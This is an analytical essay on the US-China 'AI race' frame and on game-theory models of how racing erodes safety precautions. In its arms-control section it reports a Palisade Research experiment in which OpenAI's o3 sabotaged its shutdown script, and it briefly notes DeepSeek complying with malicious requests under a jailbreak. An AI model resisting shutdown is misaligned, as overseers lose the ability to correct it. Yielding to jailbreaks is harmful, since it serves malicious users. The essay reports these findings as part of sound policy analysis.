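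Some of the most influential promoters of the race frame were worried about the dangers of AI itself. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for tighter chip controls and proposed that democracies scale up AI quickly while denying chips to their rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake, then launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Liu also names two research organisations, CSET and RAND, as influences on the Biden administration's thinking. Both received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, so the frame developed partly within the Western AI safety community. A Chinese scientist who hears American safety advocates call for cooperation may well remember that some of them also supported the chip controls.

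Transformer discloses its own ties to that history. Its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. Hashim, one of the study's four authors, edits Transformer. Liu criticised the foundation's role even though she had a financial reason to go easy on it, which makes that part of her account more credible. The study's authors, however, were not neutral when they took up the subject. Ó hÉigeartaigh had already argued in an earlier paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, that American actors had constructed the story of a race.

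The study makes a good case that companies used the race frame to get what they wanted. A separate paper, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), supports this with an analysis of congressional hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses at the hearings linked light regulation to American values and warned against copying China, and several senators then made the same link.

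It is much harder to show that the frame caused the policies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but he had heard many other objections to it. Defence spending might have risen anyway, since American generals could read China's plans. It is easy to find companies that invoke China, but those examples don't show how often the same companies won when they argued from cost or jobs. A claim can also be true even if it is profitable to make. Liu accepts that some promoters sincerely believe what they say, so claims about a finish line and China's aims need to be checked separately from their motives.

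### Whether there is a finish line

The best argument that the race has a finish line depends on AI systems that can do AI research. Each generation of such systems would help to build a better one, and progress might accelerate sharply. A country that entered this cycle a few months early could then be far ahead by the time its rival entered. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, explain that this lead might become decisive if the leader's AI located the other side's submarines and mobile missile launchers or built a reliable missile defence, since either would cancel the rival's nuclear deterrent. They add that the early stages of this cycle are arguably already visible, because AI agents now do so much of the programming at AI companies.

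Arbel and Tokson, two law professors, reply that AI knowledge leaks too quickly for a lead to last. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to improve its answers by reasoning at length beforehand. The company kept its methods secret, but the release proved that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had a reasoning model too. Knowledge also leaks through published papers, staff who change jobs, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and theft. They argue that if the United States speeds up its AI development, it may simply speed up China's as well.

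The history of the atomic bomb gives some reason to doubt that a lead in AI would last. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) points out that the American monopoly on the bomb ended after four years, though many of the bomb's builders had expected it to last. Dan Wang, whom the Lowy Institute quotes, expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He isn't sceptical about AI itself, but he doubts that getting there first would bring a lasting advantage.

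Arbel and Tokson concede that stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines are exceptions to the leak argument. Leads in both have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and practical skill that nobody can copy from a paper. Supporters of chip controls can reasonably answer that computing power is also an exception, even if ideas about models are not.

The other exception is the self-improvement cycle. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would keep accelerating, because gains from extra effort usually shrink and because chips and electricity would limit the pace. A rival would then catch up once its own systems entered the cycle. But if the leader first disabled the rival's laboratories or weapons, its lead could last. Arbel and Tokson say that this is the only way to win such a contest permanently, that it would be a war of domination, and that politicians who want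 one should say so openly.

So the dispute is about how long the interval would be and whether a government would use it to attack. Nobody can settle either question with present evidence. Drexel wrote in June 2026 that even many optimistic researchers had grown more sceptical of a sudden takeoff, whereas Rendall and colleagues, writing in October, treat it as a real danger. Chinese models have so far been about half a year behind, which fits the leak argument better, but people still directed most of the research in that period. A finish line is possible, but it is a conjecture that officials who speak of winning usually treat as fact.

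### What China's government is aiming for

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the story that China is bent on superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The best test of that conclusion is the Chinese government's publications and spending.

China's broadest AI strategy is the AI+ initiative, which aims to spread AI through the country's industries. Liu found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in it. The urgent issues it addresses are economic growth and an ageing population. However, AGI now appears in China's most important economic plan, the 15th Five-Year Plan from March 2026, which commits the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That is a weak commitment for a planning document, with no deadline or chosen method.

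The wording is also less dramatic in Chinese. The usual term for AGI, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a mind that rivals people. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Countries compete over inventions like these, but the competition doesn't end with one country winning.

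Official actions are consistent with these documents. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Liu that the Party still asks what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Liu adds that the government has made no concerted effort to centralize the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need. In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also saw no sign of a project like the Manhattan Project, and reported that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent.

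Spending is more ambiguous, because low spending can mean that China doesn't want to race or that it can't afford to. Liu compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu (now Z.ai) has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI. But Zhipu is a start-up, and the large Chinese companies spend far more. In his 2026 testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution cited reports that Alibaba would spend more than $50 billion on AI and that Big Tech companies would invest about $650 billion in 2026 alone. The gap is still enormous. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Liu that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for laboratories with fewer chips and less capital. If that is the main reason for their restraint, they could abandon it once they have better access to chips.

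The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want AGI. Chan acknowledges this for DeepSeek and Alibaba, but he told the committee that Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole were running "several different AI races" and focusing more on goals such as efficiency. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Andrew Yao and Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute devoted to AGI, both argue that true AGI will need a body to act in the physical world. Zhu also doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI.

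We can therefore conclude only that some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI and that their government is not visibly organising a sprint towards it. I think the word "visibly" is needed, because public plans show only what a government is willing to publish, and most of the people cited here who report on those plans already doubted that there was a race. Rendall and colleagues likewise say only that China does not obviously act "in public" as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. Still, a secret project on the American scale would need vast numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, which would be hard to hide for long.

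### Why an American lead might matter anyway

Many people take the contest seriously whether or not China is pursuing AGI, because their first concern is military. He and Heeks describe the Chinese army's shift towards "intelligentized warfare", which relies on AI throughout, and quote Chinese military experts who call AI-enabled combat power "a vantage point in high-end warfare". American hawks often cite similar Chinese language about seizing the "commanding heights" of technology. China's policy of civil-military fusion, which channels civilian research into weapons, makes it harder to dismiss such words as rhetoric. These concerns don't depend on the race having an end point, because an army that picks targets or breaks into networks faster than its enemy has an advantage in a fight even if the enemy catches up within a year.

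The political scientist Michael Horowitz warned in 2018 that the United States might take its military superiority for granted, as Britain's Royal Navy did when aircraft carriers arrived. But a review of Chinese military articles, cited by He and Heeks, found that most experts saw serious obstacles to using AI and expected the United States to keep its lead. This weakens the claim that China is about to overtake the United States, though an American planner could fairly reply that keeping the lead still takes work.

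Another concern is the values that companies build into their models. Because of China's rules on "core socialist values", Drexel fears that countries that buy cheap Chinese models and surveillance systems will import the Party's norms with them. This could happen even if China always stayed half a year behind, because many customers will accept a slightly weaker model that costs much less. Drexel nevertheless rejects the winner-takes-all version of the race. He thinks it distracts Washington from deciding what democratic AI should look like and from the kind of self-interested diplomacy that produced nuclear arms control.

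The hardest argument to answer is that intentions can change. Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI, and a model built to raise factory output could also help the state in a war over Taiwan. If the United States waited until Beijing's aims had visibly changed, it would be late to start building a lead. Supporters of chip controls add that the controls work. At a debate covered by IT Brief UK, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as complaining that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Some also argue that a lead would give America time to make its systems safe. Whether it would depends on how developers behave when they think a rival is chasing them.

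However, policies based on this reasoning can bring about the intentions they guard against. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which harsher American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Ó hÉigeartaigh also warns that the story of a race could become self-fulfilling. If he is right, his own conclusion that the race is a fiction may not stay true, so researchers should check Chinese policy again each year and not rely on what it was in 2025.

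The race frame is only partly fiction. Commercial and military competition is real, as is censorship in Chinese models, and even Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having. The criticism is strongest against the claim that China's government is racing towards AGI, for which there is little public evidence. It also undermines the argument that because a lead is useful, it is worth any sacrifice, which would follow only if the race had a finish line and it were close. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself, as Liu quotes him, applies the phrase "dangerous fiction" to the race for decisive strategic advantage, not to the rivalry in general.

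### How a technology becomes a security matter

Political scientists call what happened to AI in Washington securitisation. This means treating a subject as a matter of national security, so that ordinary debate and exchange about it become suspect. According to He and Heeks, securitisation presents another state as a threat serious enough to justify exceptional measures. They argue that talk of an arms race or a cold war does this, while talk of competition alone needn't.

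AI became a security matter in stages. People with authority, such as Schmidt's commission, identified the threat. Politicians of both parties accepted it, including the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, who warned that a country that fell behind on AI would "fall behind everywhere". The government then took steps that it would not take in ordinary trade, above all the chip controls. Finally, officials began to judge unrelated questions by whether the answer might help China. Deciding whether a company should test its model before release normally means weighing benefits against drawbacks, as it does for drugs or cars. Now anyone who favours such testing has to show that they are not weakening the United States. Arbel and Tokson quote an extreme example from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who said that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

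Calling this securitisation doesn't mean the threat is false. He and Heeks set out the case for treating AI as a security matter: most AI has both civilian and military uses, software crosses borders more easily than missiles, and governments are already paying for AI weapons. Few people would object to secrecy around a model that can design a pathogen. But the security label spreads from the dangerous parts of AI to everything related to them, including research that would make the technology safer for both countries.

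China also presents AI as a security issue, though the initiative comes more from the state than from companies. The scholar Jinghan Zeng, whose work He and Heeks review, argues that the central government does this to mobilise local governments, businesses and the public. Each side's language then serves as evidence to the other that the threat is real.

Exchange between researchers comes under the same suspicion. In the spring of 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists and called for more international cooperation on AI rules. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and the head of the Meta-funded group that had advertised the race said that lawmakers who wanted more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. A young scientist who needs a visa, a grant or a security clearance has more to lose from such an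 appearance than a senator does.

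## How belief in a race changes the incentive to be careful

A developer that believes it is in a race has a reason to take fewer precautions, even if it fears an accident as much as before. It loses little by testing a model for another three months when no rival is close, but it could lose a great deal if a rival might use those months to gain a permanent advantage. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when this reason outweighs the fear of an accident.

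### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Differences in capability mostly decide the race when μ is large, but when μ is small, a team can get far ahead by taking fewer precautions.

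Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe, working AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to real AI research, where organisations know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. Both teams face the same choice, so they settle on the same s and each wins half the time. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/μ. Against this, the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, which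 costs it ε/2. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

s = μ/(2e), or 1 if that is smaller.

With μ = 1 and e = 1, both teams choose s = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. At e = 0.6 the risk is about 17%. At e = 0.5 both teams take full precautions and there is no risk. The three cases involve the same technology and differ only in how the teams view a rival's success. These percentages illustrate how the incentive works and are not forecasts, because nobody knows the real values of μ and e.

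The race frame raises e. Someone who expects the winner to dominate the world permanently, and expects China to use that power badly, has reason to put e close to 1. If a Chinese success would only take some customers from American companies, e is low. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative is to fall behind. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which, taken literally, puts e above 1, outside the model's range. A false belief about the rival does as much damage as a true one, because teams act on what they expect.

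Armstrong and colleagues give both teams the same enmity, but their equations also work with unequal values. If one team has e = 1 and the other e = 0.5, with μ = 1, the hostile team chooses a safety level of about 0.68. The tolerant team, which would have taken full precautions against a rival like itself, drops to about 0.78, and the risk of disaster is about 28%. The tolerant team takes fewer precautions because a win by a careless rival is more dangerous, so it has more reason to win itself. Developers in Beijing could therefore become less careful even if only Washington saw AI development as a race.

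### More teams and more information

When n teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, the formula becomes s = μ/(ne). Five teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 choose s = 0.2, and the risk of disaster rises to 80%. Cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning by as much as before, but the team now wins only one time in five, so the added risk leads to disaster less often.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams with μ = 1:

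| Enmity | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 0.6 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team cuts safety because it can't win otherwise. When both teams know both capabilities, a leader that is only just ahead also has to cut safety to stop the other from overtaking. What teams know also changes the effect of adding more of them. If each knows only its own capability, extra teams increase the danger when capability matters little relative to cutting safety (low μ). They reduce it when capability matters a lot (high μ), because only weak teams cut safety and the winner of a large field is seldom weak.

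The information in the model concerns only who is ahead, so this result isn't an argument against all contact between Western and Chinese researchers. Sharing knowledge of how to make systems safe has a different effect. If joint research halved the delay that precautions cause, this would have the same effect as doubling μ, and two teams that knew neither their own capability nor each other's would then take full precautions even at e = 1. The model therefore supports sharing safety methods but not revealing how capable the next system is. In practice researchers can't always separate the two, because a test for dangerous abilities also reveals how capable a system is. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of trust, and they recommend building trust between nations and merging teams into joint projects.

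### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

Simpler models leave out the numbers for capability and give each country two choices, to be careful or to race. The table shows what a country gains from each choice.

| | The other country is careful | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 or 5 | 2 |

With 3 in the lower left, this is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Each country does best if both are careful and worst if it alone is careful. Let p be the probability that the other country is careful. Being careful then yields 4p on average, and racing yields 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Being careful is the better choice only if 4p is more than 2 + p, or p is above 2/3. Two governments that both prefer the careful outcome will therefore still race if each sees only a 60% chance that the other will be careful.

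With 5 in place of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing now yields 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for any probability p that the other country is careful, so a government would race even if it trusted its rival completely. Both countries end up with 2, although each would get 4 if both were careful, and only a change in the payoffs can change this outcome.

Contact between scientists is far more useful in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, good evidence that Chinese laboratories test for loss of control could raise an American government's estimate of the chance that China will cooperate (p) from 60% to 70%, and so change the government's best choice. In a prisoner's dilemma the same evidence would not change that choice, though the scientists could still help by designing inspections that make cheating harder.

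So the dispute about racing is largely about what a country would gain by racing alone. People who expect the winner to control its AI and dominate permanently will put that payoff at 5 or more. Those who think a rushed system might escape control, or that the rival would catch up in half a year, will put it at 3 or less.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, try to show that the game is a stag hunt even for a selfish country. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 3 from mutual restraint, 4 from racing alone, 2 from a mutual race and 0 from restraint alone. They first lower the value of a mutual race to 1, because a race makes catastrophes more likely, but racing remains the better choice. They then lower the value of racing alone to 3, because a lead may not bring lasting dominance, and say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.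 But with these numbers restraint is never better than racing, and it is equally good only when the other country is certain to show restraint.

The game changes only when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of mutual restraint to 5, reasoning that countries that cooperate could also reduce the risks that remain. Restraint is then the better choice if the other side is more than one-third likely to show restraint too. They ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs rather than the exact numbers, but that order depends on how much cooperation can achieve, which their opponents doubt.

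Governments can also deliberately lower the payoff of racing alone, either by imposing severe economic sanctions on a country that breaks an agreement or through the deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed, in which each side threatens to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether deterrence is wise. If data centres became too secure to hack, governments could threaten them only with missiles, and a government might fire on a site where it wrongly suspected a secret project.

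### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Some people want America to lead in AI because they fear accidents. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could spend part of it on extra safety work while AI systems were being used to build better ones. He thought the United States could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. In his view, a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for this, but one or two months would not.

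Armstrong and colleagues' model supports part of this argument. When both teams know both capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the size of its lead and e is the enmity between the teams. If the leader chose a higher level, the second team would find it worthwhile to overtake. With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.25 gives a safety level of 0.5, and a lead of 0.5 allows full precautions. But if the campaign for a longer lead doubles both the lead and e, safety stays at 0.5. Chip controls may lengthen America's lead, but the arguments politicians make for them increase enmity on both sides.

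Supporters of speed can also argue that a slowdown could delay safety work, because researchers need advanced models to study and such models may eventually do much of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this argument and then answer it. If development goes twice as fast, researchers get half as much time with each generation of models before a more dangerous one arrives. Tests for dangerous abilities also lose most of their value if nobody is willing to stop when a model fails. And some dangers, such as the misuse of a perfectly obedient AI, require laws and agreements, which faster computers do little to speed up.

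The lead must also last long enough for the leader to use it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which experts generally placed AI companies at level 2 or 3, which is too low to stop a determined state from stealing a model. A theft could wipe out the lead just when the leader had planned to slow down.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the country in the lead would slow down. Aschenbrenner assumed that Washington would want a safety regime, but in their view the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people intend. Aschenbrenner also seemed to assume that China wouldn't attack before it lost the race, and that America could then either frighten Beijing into accepting its terms or overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses. Officials who built the lead believing that a rival's success would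 be a catastrophe will also find it hard to give up even a month of it.

The triple risk in the title of Rendall and colleagues' paper is losing the race, provoking a war and losing control of AI. A lead directly reduces only the risk of losing the race. They are less certain about the risk of war than their title suggests, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an apparently harmless data centre. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where the two countries might fight anyway. Two of the three authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the agreement between the two papers isn't independent support.

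An American monopoly could also help someone become a dictator in America. Amodei takes that danger seriously. The Decoder reports that the central demand of his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* is that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. This principle is sound, but enforcing it takes laws and courts, which a government in a hurry may see as obstacles. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, rejects the whole strategy as contrary to America's security.

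The extra time from a lead therefore helps only if the leader can keep its models secure, is willing to stop, and hasn't made its rival more reckless by gaining that lead. Aschenbrenner explains why the time would be valuable, but gives little reason to expect that a government that had just won a race would stop.

### Trading regulation for speed

A government that accepts the race frame may give up safety rules for speed. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, defines the "Regulation Sacrifice" as the view that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk oversight could bring. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". A proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws passed the House of Representatives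 that May but never became law.

Abiri argues that giving up regulation for a lead makes sense only if the lead lasts, rules seriously slow developers, and speed without safeguards makes the country safer overall. He disputes all three. To show that leads don't last, he says the gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. That figure comes from Stanford's index and has the same weakness as its later Arena percentages, but the lag of about half a year supports his point better. If a country repeals a law for a six-month lead, the law may stay repealed long after the lead is gone.

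His evidence that rules don't slow innovation is weaker. Much of the research comes from environmental law, where one review found generally small effects on competitiveness. AI companies may be different, because they compete over months. A compulsory test that delayed every release by three months would use up half of a six-month lead, whereas a two-week delay would hardly matter. How much regulation slows a company therefore depends on the particular rule, and framing AI as a race discourages politicians from asking about particular rules.

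Abiri argues that deregulation weakens security by letting the most dangerous AI abilities spread. He expects large-scale disinformation and cyberattacks first, then help with biological weapons, and eventually AI that nobody can control. Screening DNA orders and requiring risk tests would make biological attacks harder. American rules won't bind Chinese companies that publish their models' weights, as a supporter of deregulation can point out, but delaying the spread of these abilities by even a few months helps defenders. Someone can accept that the contest with China is real and still want those rules.

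### The case against arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that no treaty can solve the problem. They expect China to sign an agreement and then cheat. American companies would obey the treaty because American courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies didn't have to. China would gain even from a treaty that slowed everyone down, because it is behind and could use the time to catch up. They compare this to the Treaty of Versailles, which Germany broke openly while other powers lacked the will to respond, and to the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. They add that a country that honours a treaty learns less about the restricted weapons than one that secretly keeps working on them.

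They also think nobody could check compliance. The same AI model can draft a legal brief, write a fraudulent email and help design a protein, and an inspector could not tell these uses apart. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of their paper that makes this argument. They instead propose that the United States deny China chips, chipmaking tools and expertise, and develop its own AI as quickly as possible.

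This argument is strong because it works in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. If China will race regardless of what it signs, p is zero, and being careful alone is a mistake in either game. Dodge and Hochberg only need to claim that the other side can't be trusted, not that racing is attractive.

But some of their evidence also counts against their plan. They describe how Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. If smugglers can get around export controls, some chips will still reach China under a policy of denying them. Large data centres are also easier to detect than a change in a model's behaviour. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that monitoring them will remain possible as long as frontier development needs so much hardware, though they concede that better algorithms could reduce that need and that inspections might expose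 commercial secrets.

Dodge and Hochberg's larger omission is the risk from America's own systems. They cite a Palisade Research experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when told to allow the shutdown. They conclude that it is extremely important to find some way to control the spread of such technology. But developers who go as fast as possible have less time to correct this behaviour. In Armstrong's terms, Dodge and Hochberg count the harm from a rival's success but leave out 1 − s, the chance that the winner's own AI causes a disaster.

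Their doubts about cheating apply to treaties that limit what countries may build, not to scientific contact. Comparing ways of detecting deception in a model, for example, doesn't depend on either government keeping a promise. But their warning about President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme does apply to scientific contact. The programme gave countries civilian nuclear technology and training, some of which ended up in weapons programmes. Whether AI safety research carries a similar risk depends on what researchers share.

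### How expecting a race can start one

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race whatever happens. They say no government is in that situation, because its own conduct affects what the rival does.

In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, suppose each government thinks there is a 75% chance that the other will be careful. Both are careful, because the chance is above the 2/3 needed to make that the better choice. The American president then declares that the country is in a race it must win. The Chinese government lowers its estimate to 60% and begins to race. The US government notices and races too. Each country now gets 2 instead of 4, and the president appears to have been right about the race. Deogin (2024), in *Against Aschenbrenner*, calls this kind of story "performative", meaning it helps create the dangerous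 world it claims to describe.

There is no clear sign so far that belief in a race has produced one. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum judged that the US and China weren't yet racing to AGI, because governments had invested relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their models' weights. China's government has still not visibly begun a sprint to AGI, despite years of American talk about a race, though a shortage of chips could explain this just as well as a lack of interest could.

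The same process can work in reverse. A country that visibly tests its models and delays a release when they fail gives its rival a reason to raise p. The delay makes the signal more convincing because the country gives something up by waiting.

### What the models leave out

Both kinds of model simplify the race so much that they can mislead. Armstrong and colleagues assume that one developer wins and that only the winner can cause a disaster. If a rival can catch up within half a year, coming first is worth less and developers are less tempted to cut corners. But a company in third place can also release a dangerous model. Rendall and colleagues add that developers will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone. They cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects to build AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety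 concerns.

The models also have each side choose once, whereas real developers release new systems every few months and can see some of what their rivals do, so they can learn and change their minds. Repetition can make cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who cheats now may be punished in the next round. That threat works only while players expect another round. Someone who believes the next breakthrough will end the contest has little reason to protect a reputation, which weakens one of the main incentives to cooperate.

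Another weakness of the two-country game is that it treats each country as a single decision-maker, when five leading American companies compete with one another as well as with China. In Armstrong's formula, five teams with μ = 1 that know nobody's capability take full precautions only if e is 0.2 or lower. For a company that stands to lose its customers and investors to a competitor, e could easily be higher than that even without a foreign rival. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would leave this pressure in place unless each government also bound its own companies.

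Governments can regulate companies at home but not companies abroad. When officials reject domestic safety rules because of China, they also give up the best remedy for the race among companies in their own country. Outsiders can rarely tell whether domestic or foreign competition led to a particular decision. For example, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence, then disbanded the team in 2024, reportedly without having kept the promise. Competition with other American companies could explain that as easily as fear of China could.

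## How AI safety comes to look like a foreign demand in China

Framing AI as a race also changes how people in China hear calls for caution. When the US government or an American company asks for restraint in AI but also supports chip controls or says that the United States must stay ahead, Chinese readers conclude that China is the country that would have to hold back. Chinese scientists who argue for safety tests or slower releases then seem to be repeating a rival's demand, even if they reached that view on their own years earlier.

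The clearest testimony that American talk of an AI race makes it harder to argue for AI safety in China is a single remark. President Trump launched the AI Action Plan at a "Winning the AI Race" summit in Washington on 23 July 2025, according to Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025). Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai at the time for the World AI Conference. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at one meeting there brought up the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, and said it made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for guardrails.

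The plan promised to remove rules at home and did not ask China for restraint. That gives opponents of safety rules in Beijing a different argument, that a country would be foolish to add rules when its rival has just dropped its own. American politicians use the same argument about China. Chinese advocates of guardrails can therefore seem to be doing America's work when Americans call for caution, and conceding an advantage when Americans reject it. However, the remark comes second-hand from one unnamed person, and it describes a difficulty in arguing for safeguards without showing that anyone abandoned one.

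### Anthropic's calls for a lead and for a pause

In 2026, Anthropic made it easy to suspect that AI safety was a foreign demand. Its paper *2028*, published on 14 May, asks the US government to tighten chip controls, stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, and speed up the adoption of AI in democracies. The company thinks these policies could give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) notes that Anthropic released the paper while the two presidents were meeting in Beijing.

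Anthropic argues for an American lead partly on the familiar ground that close competition makes companies and governments less careful. It also points to a CAISI test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, against 8% for the American models. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but expects them to go best while America has a large advantage, because the advantage gives America more influence over safety in China. An American reader may find this consistent, but a Chinese reader sees an offer to cooperate on the condition that China is kept one or two years behind.

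Three weeks later, on 4 June, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report on AI systems that could design their own successors. It said the world would benefit from having a way "to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Anthropic thought a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a joint one, so well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop together and be able to check on one another. The report was asking for the option to pause, not for an immediate pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) quotes the sentence about having a way to pause, but also says that Anthropic had called on the world's major laboratories to slow down or pause.

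The Fudan researchers doubt Anthropic's motives. The company had filed to go public three days before the report, shortly after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. It expressed only a vague willingness to slow its own development, and it released two new models on 9 June. It also works with American intelligence agencies, and its two limits on military use (no mass surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons) mainly protect people in the United States. The researchers warn that a corporate call for a pause could become a rhetorical tool in the contest between states. One of them, Zhang Ao, had also co-written the Fudan analysis of the May summit, which discusses *2028*, so at least one of the researchers judging the pause proposal already knew about the plan for a longer American lead.

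Much of this criticism originally came from Americans. The researchers cite David Sacks, who accused Anthropic of using fear to suppress cheaper open models; Sam Altman, who called its approach "fear-based marketing"; and the AI critic Gary Marcus, who called the June report a "bait and switch". Anthropic would have faced these objections even if it had never written about China.

Some of the criticism is also impossible to disprove, because it treats even costly decisions as marketing. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic refused a Pentagon request to drop its two limits, and it said the government's retaliation would cost it billions of dollars in revenue. That is evidence against a purely commercial motive, but the Fudan researchers treat the dispute as brand-building too.

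### How China received the pacing essay

After the employees' petition in July 2026, the main proposal to slow AI down came from Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. In an essay on 12 September, he predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down. He wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, and that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger to the world. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

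The next day the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. On the Monday, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Stan reports that the commerce ministry saw the essay as more proof that the United States wanted technological hegemony. The Korea Times instead presents the ministry's remarks as a reply to the FBI and two other American agencies, which had accused Chinese developers of "malicious" distillation a few days earlier. The two disputes came so close together that Chinese readers could easily take them for one campaign.

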